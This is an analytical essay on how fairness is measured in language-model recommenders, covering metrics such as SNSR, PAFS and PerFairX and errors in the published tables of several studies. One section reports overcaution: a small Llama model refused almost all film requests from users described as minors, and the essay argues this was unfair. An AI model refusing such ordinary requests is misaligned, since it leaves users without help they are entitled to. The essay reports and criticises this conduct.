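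Zhang and colleagues' film results show a milder version of the same problem. Every religion changed the lists more than any gender did, since the highest average similarity for religion (0.406) is below the lowest for gender (0.459). Yet SNSR is smaller for religion. With PRAG\*, which takes the order of the titles into account, SNSR is larger for religion (0.116) than for gender (0.093). Whether ChatGPT was less fair about religion or about gender therefore depends on the similarity measure. The SERP\* results don't resolve this, because the published values are too low for the printed formula, which makes any range computed from them too small by an unknown factor.

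SNSR can also get worse when a model's lists become more stable. Goksu and colleagues retrained their model with equal numbers of examples from older and younger viewers. Overlap with the neutral list rose from 0.820 to 0.831, and overlap between the two ages rose from 0.841 to 0.847. SNSR also rose, from 0.0017 to 0.0077, which indicates less fairness. The change is tiny and, with one training run for each version, may be due to chance. Goksu and colleagues treat all these figures as signs of sensitivity to demographic descriptions, not as direct evidence of discrimination, which seems right.

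A more troubling example comes from Rotar and colleagues, who tried to reduce bias in one version of their prompt by telling the model to make sure that its recommendations were "not biased with regards to" gender. This instruction led the models to recommend more news about women, such as women's sport and women's achievements, when the prompt used the pronoun "her", while the lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely as before. Yet the fairness score, SNSR, improved for two of the three models, falling from 0.223 to 0.195 for Gemma and from 0.138 to 0.091 for Llama.

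### Chance and the number of groups

SNSR is a range, so it depends on the two most extreme groups and tends to grow as researchers add groups, even if none of them gets different treatment. Suppose an attribute has no effect and each group's average has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The expected SNSR is then 0.011 with two groups, 0.021 with four and 0.028 with eight. The expected SNSV grows less, from about 0.006 to 0.008 and 0.009. Race had four values in FaiRLLM, so comparing its SNSR with that of an attribute that had two tends to overstate the relative unfairness by race.

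A plausible guess for the error in FaiRLLM's results is 0.01, about what 500 prompts would give if the index typically varied by 0.2 between prompts. If so, the film results for country (0.193) and race (0.166) are far too large to be chance. The music results for age, gender and race (all between 0.014 and 0.018) and the film result for body type are about the size that chance alone would produce. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is unfair on most of the attributes, but their data support this well for only a few, mainly in films, and weakly for the rest.

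They also did not report a rerun overlap. This matters less for SNSR than for the overlap itself, because variation that affects all groups alike mostly cancels. But without a rerun overlap, nobody can tell from the lowest film average for race, 0.325, how much of the change was due to race.

### Treating higher overlap as fairer

*HALF* includes a film recommendation test, one of its twelve tests, in which a higher Jaccard index with the neutral list counts as fairer, as it does for Sah and colleagues in FairEval. The test uses 400 users from the MovieLens ratings database. Each prompt gives a user's favourite genres, preferred release years and ten films the user had either rated highly or watched recently, then requests ten more films. The prompts appear with and without a description of the user, such as "Arab adult female". The 18 descriptions combine two genders, three ethnicities and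 three ages.

DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.301 when the prompt listed recently watched films and 0.340 when it listed highly rated ones, so a description replaced about half of its ten titles. *HALF* converts the first figure into a fairness score of 0.50. This score is the number of standard deviations a model is above or below the average of the eight models tested, mapped to a range from 0 to 1, so 0.50 means DeepSeek-V3 was close to that average. If the other seven models' lists had changed less, DeepSeek-V3 would have received a lower score for the same lists.

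Because *HALF* publishes the overlap for each age group, one can also calculate an SNSR for age and see whether the two approaches agree. These are the results for recently watched films:

| Model | Average overlap | Minor | Adult | Senior | SNSR for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.499 | 0.442 | 0.568 | 0.486 | 0.126 |
| Claude 4 | 0.483 | 0.447 | 0.515 | 0.487 | 0.068 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.415 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.427 | 0.057 |
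| Llama 1B | 0.366 | 0.365 | 0.378 | 0.354 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.301 | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.294 | 0.019 |
| o4-mini | 0.231 | 0.224 | 0.234 | 0.236 | 0.012 |
| Llama 8B | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.094 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3B | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.066 |

Apart from Llama 3B, average overlap and SNSR rank the models in exactly opposite orders. GPT-4.1 is the fairest by average overlap and the least fair by SNSR. This is partly arithmetic, since a model with an average overlap of 0.094 has little room for a gap between groups. But dividing each model's range by its average doesn't change the SNSR order, with 25 percent for GPT-4.1 and 2 percent for Llama 8B.

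The two numbers seem more likely to reflect different behaviour. GPT-4.1 kept more of its list for adults than for minors, perhaps because it treats users as adults when the prompt doesn't mention age. Llama 8B replaced most of its list whatever the description said, which looks more like general instability than bias about any group. If unfair treatment means treating groups differently, GPT-4.1's gap is better evidence of it than Llama 8B's low average, which is hardly evidence at all. Llama 8B's low SNSR doesn't show that it treated groups alike, though, since its lists for minors and adults may have had almost nothing in common.

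CVS Health includes FaiRLLM's measures in its LangFair software and links them to an older idea, fairness through unawareness, under which a system should not use protected attributes. A developer could meet the no-change standard for explicit descriptions by deleting them before the prompt reaches the model. That would raise every score in the table to 1, apart from ordinary variation between runs, but names, dialect and other implicit cues would still be in the prompt.

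### Is a refusal unfair?

Llama 3B scored 0.001 for minors with both kinds of prompt. It refused more than 2,200 requests, 99.4 percent of which described the user as a minor, and each refusal counted as zero overlap. *HALF* attributes the low scores of Llama 3B and Llama 8B mostly to refusals, which it describes as "safety filtering rather than demographic bias".

Refusals explain the score for minors but not the other scores. Llama 3B refused very few requests that described an adult, yet its overlap for adults was only 0.067 and 0.076. Llama 8B refused only 31 requests altogether and averaged 0.094 and 0.105. When they did answer, both models must have produced either very different lists or lists that the scoring program failed to match.

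*HALF* is inconsistent about whether the refusals were unfair. When Llama 3B refused prompts about minors in a mental-health test, the paper again attributed this to safety filtering, but added that such refusals implicitly discriminate because some groups get fewer answers than others. The same reasoning applies to films, whatever the developer's motive. An adult gets ten recommendations and a teenager with the same favourites gets none, though the prompts differ only in how they describe the user.

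The best defence of refusing minors' requests is that age is unlike race or religion. Most societies restrict what children may watch, and a cautious developer may prefer no answer to one that recommends a violent film to a twelve-year-old. This is a good reason to leave some films out but a poor reason to name none, since a model could easily list ten films suitable for children. Llama 1B's overlap for minors was almost the same as for adults, so it evidently answered them. Refusing was therefore unfair to minors, and more clearly so than giving them a different list, which might have suited them better. A refusal is more serious in the mental-health test, because the text the model declines to assess may come from a teenager who needs help.

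## The view that equal overlap across personalities shows consistent treatment

Fairness research usually compares legally protected groups, such as races and religions. In FairEval, Sah and colleagues extend the comparison to personality. They accept that the law does not protect personality types, but argue that a recommender may still serve some types better than others and that people could mistake the difference for personalisation. Extraverts, for example, might get more varied and unusual suggestions than introverts. On this view, a fair system works equally well for every type and does not favour people who resemble those in its training data.

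Older music recommenders, which learn from listening histories instead of prompts, offer some evidence that this can happen. Melchiorre, Zangerle and Schedl (2020), in *Personality Bias of Music Recommendation Algorithms*, tested three of them with two measures of accuracy. Recall is the share of the music a person listened to that the system recommended, and NDCG is also higher when that music is nearer the top of the list. Accuracy differed significantly between listeners with high and low scores on several personality traits. Wang and Chen (2021), apparently describing the same study, report that recommendations were less accurate for people high in openness, conscientiousness or extraversion and for people low in agreeableness or neuroticism. These accuracy measures don't show how varied the recommendations were.

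*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) includes personality among the ways to group users, and describes group fairness as similar treatment or similar usefulness for each group. Overlap with a neutral list doesn't directly measure usefulness, so the case for equal overlap has to rest on similar treatment. Suppose that "I am an extravert" changes three titles in a list of 25 and "I am an introvert" changes 15. The neutral list then leans towards extraverts, much as Zhang and colleagues worried that it could lean towards one race or religion. Equal overlap would rule out this lean and still allow personalisation, because each personality could change the list.

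### FairEval's design and headline results

Sah and colleagues chose 500 of their 1,000 directors for having many popular titles, defined as titles with over 5,000 reviews and an average rating above 7.5. They picked the other 500 by hand for variety, and took the 1,000 musicians from an MTV ranking. They discarded incomplete or malformed answers from the two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which might have removed any evidence that a model refused one kind of user more often than another.

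To measure consistency across personalities, they introduced the Personality-Aware Fairness Score, or PAFS:

PAFS = 1 − average over personality prompts of | sim(*p*) − mean sim |

Here sim(*p*) is the similarity between the list for personality prompt *p* and the corresponding neutral list. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the model treats all personalities alike.

The abstract reports a PAFS of up to 0.9969 for GPT-4o and 0.9997 for Gemini, and gaps between groups of up to 34.79 percent. The 34.79 percent gap is the Jaccard SNSR (the range between group averages) for Gemini's music lists, and it compares religions, not personalities. The average Jaccard index was 0.416 for the religion that changed the lists least and 0.068 for the one that changed them most, which means at most about 15 and 3 shared titles out of 25. The gap for religion was even larger, at 0.4422, on PRAG\*, which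 takes order into account.

### What PAFS measures

PAFS depends only on how close the overlaps are to one another. These examples use three personalities:

| Overlaps with the neutral list | Mean overlap | PAFS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.933 |
| 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.993 |
| 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.556 |

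A model that replaces nearly every title for everyone (third row) has a higher PAFS than one that keeps most of them (second row), and a model that replaces every title gets a perfect score, as it does on SNSR. The formula measures how evenly the lists change across personalities, and they can change evenly without being stable. Sah and colleagues nevertheless describe PAFS as showing how stable recommendations remain when personality varies.

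The scale is also narrower than it looks, because PAFS cannot fall below 0.5. The average distance from the mean is largest when every overlap is either 0 or 1. If a fraction *q* of the personalities have an overlap of 1, the mean is *q*. Those personalities are each 1 − *q* from the mean and the others are each *q*, so the average distance is 2*q*(1 − *q*). Its maximum is 0.5, when *q* is one half. To reach it, half of the personalities would have to leave the list unchanged and the other half would have to replace all of it.

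For any mean overlap *m*, the same argument gives

PAFS ≥ 1 − 2*m*(1 − *m*)

With a mean overlap of 0.05, or two to three shared titles out of 25, PAFS cannot be lower than 0.905. Replacing almost the whole list for everyone therefore guarantees a high score.

PAFS is closely related to the measures Zhang and colleagues had already proposed for demographic groups. For *n* groups, the average distance from the mean is at most the standard deviation, SNSV, and at least the range, SNSR, divided by *n*, so the score lies between 1 − SNSV and 1 − SNSR/*n*. The abstract singles out the result for the four religions in Gemini's music lists as a fairness gap. With an SNSR of 0.3479 and an SNSV of 0.1420, that result would have a PAFS between 0.86 and 0.91, which looks fairly good.

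Averaging can also hide differences between personalities. If *P* in the formula means every individual prompt, a PAFS of 0.9969 based on the Jaccard index would require more than four-fifths of the lists to share exactly the same number of titles with their neutral lists, because a single title changes the index by at least 0.02. That is hard to believe across 1,000 musicians, so Sah and colleagues presumably averaged the overlaps for each personality first. PAFS could then be 1 even if a model kept every title for half of the musicians and none for the other half when the user was an introvert, but kept two-thirds of the titles for every musician when the user was an extravert, because the average Jaccard index would be 0.5 in both cases.

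A model could have equal overlaps for every musician and still give one personality much worse recommendations. An introvert and an extravert might each keep 15 of the 25 neutral titles, while the extravert gets ten excellent new titles and the introvert gets ten poor ones. PAFS would again be 1, despite this being the kind of unequal service that Melchiorre and colleagues found in music recommenders. Reporting the mean overlap next to PAFS would distinguish stable lists from lists that change a lot but equally across personalities, but it would not reveal a difference in quality.

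### Do the scores describe personality?

The tables in FairEval list PAFS by religion, race, age and the other demographic attributes, not by personality. These are the extremes for each model and subject, with the extremes of the Jaccard index for comparison:

| Model and subject | PAFS, lowest to highest | Jaccard, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, films | 0.976 to 0.994 | 0.156 to 0.541 |
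| GPT-4o, music | 0.986 to 0.997 | 0.497 to 0.786 |
| Gemini, films | 0.944 to 0.984 | 0.064 to 0.403 |
| Gemini, music | 0.959 to 0.991 | 0.068 to 0.578 |

It is unclear which prompts produced the PAFS values. If Sah and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the values can't simply measure evenness across the groups in each column. For religion in Gemini's music lists, that would give a single value, which the calculation above put between 0.86 and 0.91, but the table has a range from 0.961 to 0.990. The researchers may have combined each religion with several personalities and calculated a score for each religion, but the paper doesn't describe such prompts or say which similarity measure went into PAFS.

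The paper by Sah and colleagues doesn't list any personality descriptions. One example it calls "personality-laden" describes a fan of the band BTS only by race and sex. Sah and colleagues leave modelling personality with the Big Five to future work. Without the wording, readers can't tell whether a PAFS of 0.99 came from introverts and extraverts, from people with different stated tastes, or from prompts that mentioned personality without specifying one. The scores are therefore weak evidence that either model treats personality types consistently.

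### Inconsistencies in the published tables

The abstract reports a PAFS of 0.9997, but this value does not appear in the tables, where Gemini's highest is 0.9910. Gemini is more consistent than GPT-4o according to the abstract's figures, but the results section concludes the opposite, with values above 0.97 for GPT-4o and about 0.95 for Gemini.

A larger problem is that 48 of Gemini's film results are identical to four decimal places to those that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 for ChatGPT's music lists. These are all 32 PRAG\* values (the highest similarity, lowest similarity, SNSR and SNSV for each of the eight attributes) and the 16 SNSR and SNSV values for SERP\*, another measure that uses rank. The earlier study also used half as many names and lists of 20 instead of 25. Separate experiments would almost never agree on 48 values by chance, so these rows cannot serve as evidence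 about Gemini unless someone explains the match.

Other values are impossible as printed. For films, Gemini's minimum SERP\* similarity is higher than its maximum for six of the eight attributes, and seven of the eight minimums are the same as those for the Jaccard index. For religion in music, the minimum SERP\* is −0.0326, but the measure cannot be negative. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since subtracting 0.0326 from the maximum, 0.1715, gives exactly the SNSR in the table, 0.1389.

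The PRAG\* values for body type in music may contain another misprint. Body type has only two groups, fat and thin, so SNSV must be half of SNSR, but the table gives an SNSV of 0.0078 and an SNSR of 0.0966. If the lowest similarity were 0.6907 instead of the printed 0.6097, SNSR would be 0.0156, which is twice the printed SNSV.

Gemini's Jaccard values for films also conflict with one another. "American" is listed under both continent and country, and both should produce the prompt "I am an American fan of". Yet the highest average for any continent is 0.215 and the lowest for any country is 0.316, so the same prompt would need two different averages. In Zhang and colleagues' film data, the highest values for continent and country are identical, as one would expect if American fans ranked highest in both.

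GPT-4o's table has fewer visible errors, but it still has some. For gender in films under PRAG\*, SNSV (the standard deviation) is 0.0188 and SNSR (the range) is 0.0289, although a standard deviation cannot exceed half the range. The Jaccard gap for religion in Gemini's music lists has no such contradiction, and religion also produced the largest Jaccard gap in GPT-4o's music lists, at 0.190. The finding about religion therefore has more support than the personality scores do.

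Sah and colleagues' project page repeats the headline figures of 0.9969, 0.9997 and 34.79 percent and shows no correction.

### The 2026 paper on uncertainty

A later paper by Sah and colleagues, the one containing the Selena Gomez prompts, was published in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. It covers only Gemini 1.5 Flash, again with 1,000 directors, 1,000 musicians and lists of 25. The abstract reports an SNSR of 0.1363 and an SNSV of 0.0507, which are the Jaccard figures for continent in music. The figures for religion in the same table are much larger, at 0.3479 and 0.1420.

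The fairness table in the 2026 paper repeats the SNSR and SNSV values from FairEval's Gemini table, including the film values that match Zhang and colleagues' music results, so these are not new measurements that confirm the earlier ones. FairEval also reported that PRAG\* stayed above 0.7214 for GPT-4o when prompts contained typos or were in French, and fell as low as 0.5892 for Gemini. The text of the 2026 paper attributes both figures to Gemini under different conditions.

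The main new subject is uncertainty, which Sah and colleagues propose to measure by entropy. For outcomes with probabilities *pᵢ*, the usual formula is

entropy = − sum of *pᵢ* × log₂ *pᵢ*

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Four candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02 have an entropy of about 1.4 bits, compared with 2 bits if each had a probability of 0.25. Measuring the entropy of a whole list is much harder, because a model could produce very many lists.

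The abstract says that the study quantifies uncertainty in this way, but the paper gives no entropy values for Gemini and relies instead on a review of other studies. In one of these, Kweon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and GPT models to recommend films and groceries. They found that small changes to a prompt greatly altered the output and that higher entropy was associated with worse rankings. Their results support the claim that uncertain recommendations tend to be less reliable, but they can't show how uncertain Gemini was about the lists in the paper's own study.

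Entropy could still help with the main weakness of PAFS. If many titles are about equally likely, adding almost any words to the prompt might replace much of the list, whichever personality they describe. Overlap would then be low for every personality, so PAFS would be high and, taken alone, would indicate fair treatment. Measuring entropy for the neutral prompt would help researchers recognise such cases.

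The paper adds little about personality itself. The Selena Gomez prompts name no trait, and the paper leaves full prompt details to an online appendix. It reports how much PAFS varies within each demographic attribute, but not the scores themselves. For films, this range is between 0.031 and 0.036 for every attribute, although the Jaccard range is more than six times as large for religion as for body type. These figures don't show which personality type, if any, gets different recommendations from the others.

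This paper leaves modelling the Big Five to future work, although Sah had already used Big Five profiles in PerFairX. PerFairX also scores how well the recommendations fit each personality, so a large change to the list can improve a model's score.

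## The view that a changed list can be good personalisation

Someone who asks for films and adds "I am an introvert" presumably expects it to affect the recommendations. On this view, a model that returns the same titles with and without the description, giving a Jaccard index of 1 with the neutral list, has failed by ignoring part of the request. A low index may be a success. A good bookseller also asks customers about themselves before suggesting anything, and people don't usually call the resulting differences in recommendations bias.

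The argument is strongest when the user has given the description in order to get personalised recommendations. It is weaker for details stored from an earlier chat session and for implicit cues. In Kantharuban and colleagues' example of an implicit cue, a mention of volunteering led a model to recommend universities by inferred race. The argument also assumes that personality is a useful guide to taste, and that the new titles suit the user at least as well as the ones they replaced. Overlap with the neutral list can't confirm either assumption.

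### How well personality predicts taste

Much of recommender researchers' interest in personality comes from the problem of new users. A conventional recommender learns from what people have watched or bought, so it has no data on someone who has just joined (the "cold start" problem) and very little on someone who has rated only a few items. A personality test could supply some of the missing information. Dhelim, Aung and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Personality-Aware Recommendation Systems*, credit personality-aware systems with solving both problems. *Big-Five, MPTI, Eysenck or HEXACO* (2021) reports that a model combining several theories of personality did especially well with new users.

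Personality correlates only weakly with taste, at least in music. Schäfer and Mehlhorn (2017), in *Can personality traits predict musical style preferences?*, pooled earlier studies to calculate the average correlation between each of six traits (the Big Five and sensation seeking) and each of five broad styles of music. The 30 correlations had an average size of 0.058, and only six exceeded 0.1. The largest were for openness. *Musical Preferences are Linked to Cognitive Styles* describes the correlations as consistent across studies but below 0.30. For example, people high in openness tend to prefer blues, jazz, classical and folk, while extraverted and agreeable people tend to prefer genres such as pop, soul and dance.

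A trait that has a correlation of 0.1 with a taste predicts that taste only weakly. If both follow a normal distribution, someone with above-average openness has a 53 percent chance of liking the style more than average, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation. With a correlation of 0.058 the chance is 52 percent, and with 0.30 it is 60 percent.

Some studies report stronger links, but they predict personality from taste. In *Just the Way You Are*, Anderson, Gil and colleagues (2021) analysed 17.6 million songs that 5,808 Spotify users played over three months. From 211 measures of mood, genre, demographics and listening habits, they predicted the Big Five with "moderate to high accuracy", and present this as evidence against the meta-analysis. *Musical Preferences Predict Personality* (2018) reports that taste predicted personality, especially openness and extraversion, beyond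 what demographics explained. It used two samples of about 22,000 people, one reacting to unfamiliar music and the other using Facebook Likes. *Movies' Content Features Predict the Personalities of Their Fans* reports that keywords describing a film's content predicted its fans' personalities better than genre and demographics alone.

Both sets of results can be right. If 25 unrelated features of someone's listening each had a correlation of 0.1 with openness, together they would predict openness with a correlation of √(25 × 0.1²) = 0.5, but openness would still predict each feature with a correlation of only 0.1. A recommender given the statement "I am open to new experiences" has to predict many tastes from one trait, which is harder than predicting the trait from many tastes.

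This evidence supports adjusting a list for a trait more than replacing most of the list. A weak hint is enough reason to choose between two otherwise equally appealing films, and a model may face many such choices, so even a large change isn't necessarily a mistake. But a weak hint is a poor reason to drop a film that almost everyone likes. A stated taste, such as a preference for emotional stories, justifies a much larger change.

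A model can also infer personality from what a user has already said they like. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, tested whether this helps, using multiple-choice questions about what a user would prefer. At least one of the three wrong answers looks attractive to anyone who doesn't know the user's preference, so a model that gives everyone the same sensible answer will often be wrong. With no information about the user, the model got 25.75 percent right, about the same as guessing. Given five of the user's preferences on other subjects, it got 29.25 percent right if they reflected a mixture of traits, and 63 percent if they all reflected the trait behind the question. On PrefEval, an existing test not designed around personality, the corresponding figures were 46.25, 67.5 and 82.5 percent.

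However, the preferences and correct answers in both tests are synthetic, and Zhao and colleagues built theirs around personality traits. The results show that a model can apply a link between personality and taste, but not that the link is as strong in real people. Zhao and colleagues also ran a small check with real people, in which fifteen annotators answered questions matched to their own dominant traits and approved of the intended answer 91 percent of the time.

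### Comparing lists with what people like

To tell whether a changed list is an improvement, researchers need to know what the user likes, which companies can learn from what users do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, had a small Gemini model write descriptions of people's interests from their viewing histories and suggest related new interests. When they tested these descriptions for more than 30 days on a video platform with billions of users, watch time was 0.04 percent higher than in a control group, a small but statistically significant gain. In a separate survey, 71 percent of users expressed a strong interest in more videos on a topic the model had identified.

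Once shown, videos chosen for the new interests were 13.6 percent more likely to be watched than videos chosen for existing ones. But the platform showed them 41 percent less often, so its ranking program may have selected only the most promising ones. The experiment also supports personalisation in general more than the use of personality traits, because the descriptions covered specific interests, such as a particular Bengali television series.

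Researchers without access to a platform can use old ratings instead. Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, object that Zhang and colleagues' benchmark treats every difference between lists as possible unfairness, even when the new list suits the user better. They selected 150 users from the MovieLens film ratings and 150 from the music service Last.fm, and divided each user's history by date. They built the prompt from the earlier part, giving favourite genres, a range of years and ten titles. The later part, averaging 27 films or 63 music items per user, showed what the person went on to choose.

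They picked the ten titles at random, by highest rating or by most recent date. They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini for ten recommendations, with and without stating the user's sex, age or both.

Deldjoo and Di Noia calculated the usual Jaccard index between the neutral list and the list with the description. They also calculated the index using only the titles that the user's later history showed they liked, a measure they call true preference alignment.

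The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose that a user later turns out to like films A, B, F and G, and that the neutral list is A, B, C, D, E, which contains two of them. These are three possible lists with a description:

| List with the description | Jaccard with the neutral list | Liked films in the list | Jaccard for liked films only |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, E, H, I | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, F, G, H | 0.25 | 4 | 0.50 |
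| F, G, H, I, J | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The usual index is highest for C, D, E, H, I, which contains nothing the user likes. It is lower for A, B, F, G, H, which has twice as many liked films as the neutral list. Deldjoo and Di Noia describe a similar case in which a user likes comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. When the prompt calls the user a teenage girl, the model recommends films such as *Ghostbusters* and *Die Hard*. This list closely resembles the neutral one, but it contains none of the films the user liked, while the neutral list contains two. The high overlap makes the model seem fair even though this list serves the user worse than the neutral one.

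The example also shows a weakness in true preference alignment, which is still a measure of overlap. It gives 0 both to the list C, D, E, H, I, which is useless to this user, and to the list F, G, H, I, J, which is as good as the neutral list. It gives only 0.50 to the best list of the three, because the two additional liked films lower the score. Counting the liked films in each list would answer the question more directly.

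These are the average results for films when the prompt stated the user's sex:

| How the ten titles were chosen | All titles, men | All titles, women | Liked titles only, men | Liked titles only, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Highest rated | 0.676 | 0.613 | 0.068 | 0.053 |
| Most recent | 0.634 | 0.592 | 0.046 | 0.038 |

The two lists shared about eight films out of ten when the prompt included the highest-rated or most recent titles, but only about three when it included random titles. There is no obvious reason why stating a user's sex would matter so much more with random titles. The overlap may have dropped because the program drew a new random set of ten titles for each prompt, so that the two prompts also differed in viewing history.

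The values for liked titles are all close to zero, probably because many lists contained few films, or none, that the user went on to like. Deldjoo and Di Noia nevertheless conclude that true preference alignment reveals less unfairness, with values of SNSR and SNSV consistently "3 to 10 times lower". Their tables don't support this. SNSR for sex was 0.021 with random titles and 0.001 with liked titles, a factor of 21. The three pairs of SNSV values they give as examples differ by factors of four, about two and about 1.6.

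The gap between men and women shrank in some cases, mainly because the overlap values were so low. With the highest-rated titles, SNSR fell from 0.064 to 0.015 but rose from 10 to 25 percent of the average overlap.

The choice of comparison also affected which model looked fairer. GPT-3.5 generally had smaller gaps between groups when Deldjoo and Di Noia compared all titles, and GPT-4o mini had smaller gaps when they compared only liked titles. They infer that GPT-4o mini's lists suited users better. That may be true, but the similarity scores can't show it because they don't count liked titles. For the same reason, the results don't show whether stating a user's sex made the recommendations better or worse.

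Even a direct count would score a film the user never saw as a miss, however much they would have enjoyed it. It would also favour a neutral list full of popular films, because people are more likely to have seen them.

### PerFairX

Sah's PerFairX applies the same idea to personality by scoring both how well a list fits the user and how much it overlaps with the neutral list. The study used five MovieLens users and five Last.fm users, and requested lists of 15 from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The personality prompt also states a taste in stories, and the neutral prompt asks for popular titles, so even a perfect fit could come from those differences instead of the trait.

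Sah inferred these users' traits from their behaviour, especially the genres they chose, rather than from a personality test. Science fiction and documentaries were linked to openness, for example, and romance to agreeableness. The fit scores then compare those traits with the genres of the recommended titles. A user who watches many romances is therefore classed as agreeable, and a list of romances counts as a good fit. A recommender could score well by using the viewing history, without modelling personality.

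A small survey that Sah reports also mixes up traits and tastes. It asked 120 people which of three fictional characters was least likely to enjoy *Interstellar*, and four-fifths chose an imaginative professor who enjoys historical dramas. The professor's imagination represents openness, which Sah links to science fiction, so the respondents seem to have relied on his stated taste rather than the trait. Sah criticises four language models for missing a mismatch between the film and the professor's personality, but the mismatch is with his taste in films.

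PerFairX has two fit scores. The Personality Alignment Score (PAS) is the cosine similarity between the user's five trait scores, *p*, and five scores inferred from the genres in the list, *g*:

PAS = (*p* · *g*) / (|*p*| × |*g*|)

It equals 1 when the two sets of scores are in the same proportions. Genre-Personality Alignment (GPA) goes through the genres in the list and adds up the user's scores for the traits linked to each one. These are the results, with the neutral prompt's score before each arrow and the personality prompt's score after it:

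| Subject and model | PAS | GPA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, ChatGPT | 0.749 → 0.739 | 0.709 → 0.407 | 0.250 |
| Films, DeepSeek | 0.280 → 0.848 | 0.713 → 0.336 | 0.180 |
| Music, ChatGPT | 0.782 → 0.728 | 0.695 → 0.421 | 0.240 |
| Music, DeepSeek | 0.315 → 0.872 | 0.731 → 0.352 | 0.190 |

Both models kept only about five or six of the 15 neutral titles. Sah concludes that personality prompts significantly improve the fit, but six of the eight fit scores fell. Only DeepSeek's PAS rose, and its neutral film lists had started at just 0.280, compared with 0.749 for ChatGPT's. Such a low starting score is strange because both models received the same neutral prompt, which would probably produce many of the same famous films, and their neutral lists had almost the same GPA.

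The fall in GPA may not mean a worse fit either. As printed, the formula adds to the score for every matching genre, so a varied list of hits can score higher than a well-chosen list of romances. This would explain the fall only if the personality lists covered fewer genres, but Sah's diversity score rose for both models, from 0.033 to 0.310 for ChatGPT's films. The rise is also hard to reconcile with Sah's description of the personality lists as narrow.

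The study includes a more direct test, precision, which is the fraction of recommended titles that were relevant to the user. For films it was 0.05 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for DeepSeek, or about one and two titles out of 15. Sah reports precision only for the personality prompts, so readers can't tell whether the personality description made the lists more or less relevant. The values are also puzzling, because five lists of 15 contain 75 titles, and a precision of 0.05 would require 3.75 of them to be relevant.

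### A score that rewards both fit and overlap

Sah combines eight results into one score, with equal weights:

PerFairX score = PAS + GPA + (1 − DP) + (1 − EO) + ILF + Jaccard + precision + recall

DP and EO are gaps between demographic groups, ILF is the diversity score, and recall is the fraction of all relevant titles that the list includes. A model usually has to replace some neutral titles to fit a particular person better, which lowers overlap. Sah also treats overlap inconsistently. The results table marks a lower Jaccard index as better, but the combined score adds the index, so a higher index improves the score.

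For films, DeepSeek scored 2.895 and ChatGPT 1.994, but both would have scored higher by ignoring the personality description. If each had returned its neutral film list both times, its Jaccard index would have been 1. Using the published results for the neutral prompt, the totals would then have been at least 3.84 for DeepSeek and 3.05 for ChatGPT before adding precision and recall. Also leaving out the Jaccard index, the neutral lists still score higher than the personality lists, at 2.84 against 2.53 for DeepSeek and 2.05 against 1.68 for ChatGPT.

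Personality also explains little of DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT. For films, the lead is 0.901, of which the diversity score accounts for 0.658 and the two fit scores together for only 0.038. Sah describes ChatGPT as slightly fairer to demographic groups, but the tables show larger gaps for ChatGPT in both films and music. With five users per subject, the smaller group in any comparison of two groups, such as men and women, has at most two people.

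## The view that much of the change is ordinary variation

In PerFairX, ChatGPT's film lists with and without a personality description shared about six of 15 titles. The size of the effect depends on how many titles two lists from the same prompt would have shared. If two neutral lists typically share 14, the description and the words around it replaced about eight titles, but if they typically share only six, there may be no effect to explain. On this view, researchers should attribute a change to a persona cue only once they know how much lists differ when the prompt stays the same and when it changes in a way that should not matter.

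Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compared to What?* that repeating the prompt is not enough, because any edit that changes a person's gender also changes the wording, and a model may react to the wording alone. They therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text, which they liken to a placebo. In one test, two Llama models answered yes-or-no questions about the care of 100 patients, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Yang and colleagues changed either the patient's stated gender or the style of the description. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers by more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 the change was not detectably larger than the change from a paraphrase.

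### Repeating and rewording a buyer's question

Jack and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in their study of brand recommendations. They sent 50 buyers' questions 30 times each, within one day, to GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models could search the web, and each ran at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. These are the average Jaccard indices for two runs of the same question:

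| Setting | Recommended brands | Websites retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, low effort | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.59 | 0.74 |

To test rewordings, they wrote about five variants of each of about 20 questions and ran every variant 20 times on three of the four settings. Variants with the same meaning, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM", had an average index of 0.288 (95 percent interval 0.215 to 0.361). Variants that added a constraint, such as a region or the size of the buyer's company, averaged 0.135 (0.098 to 0.175). A GPT answer and a Claude answer to the same question averaged 0.33, so rewording a question seemed to change the brands at least as much as switching to another company's model. If film lists behave similarly, an index of 0.29 between a neutral list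 and an introvert's list would not be evidence that introversion matters.

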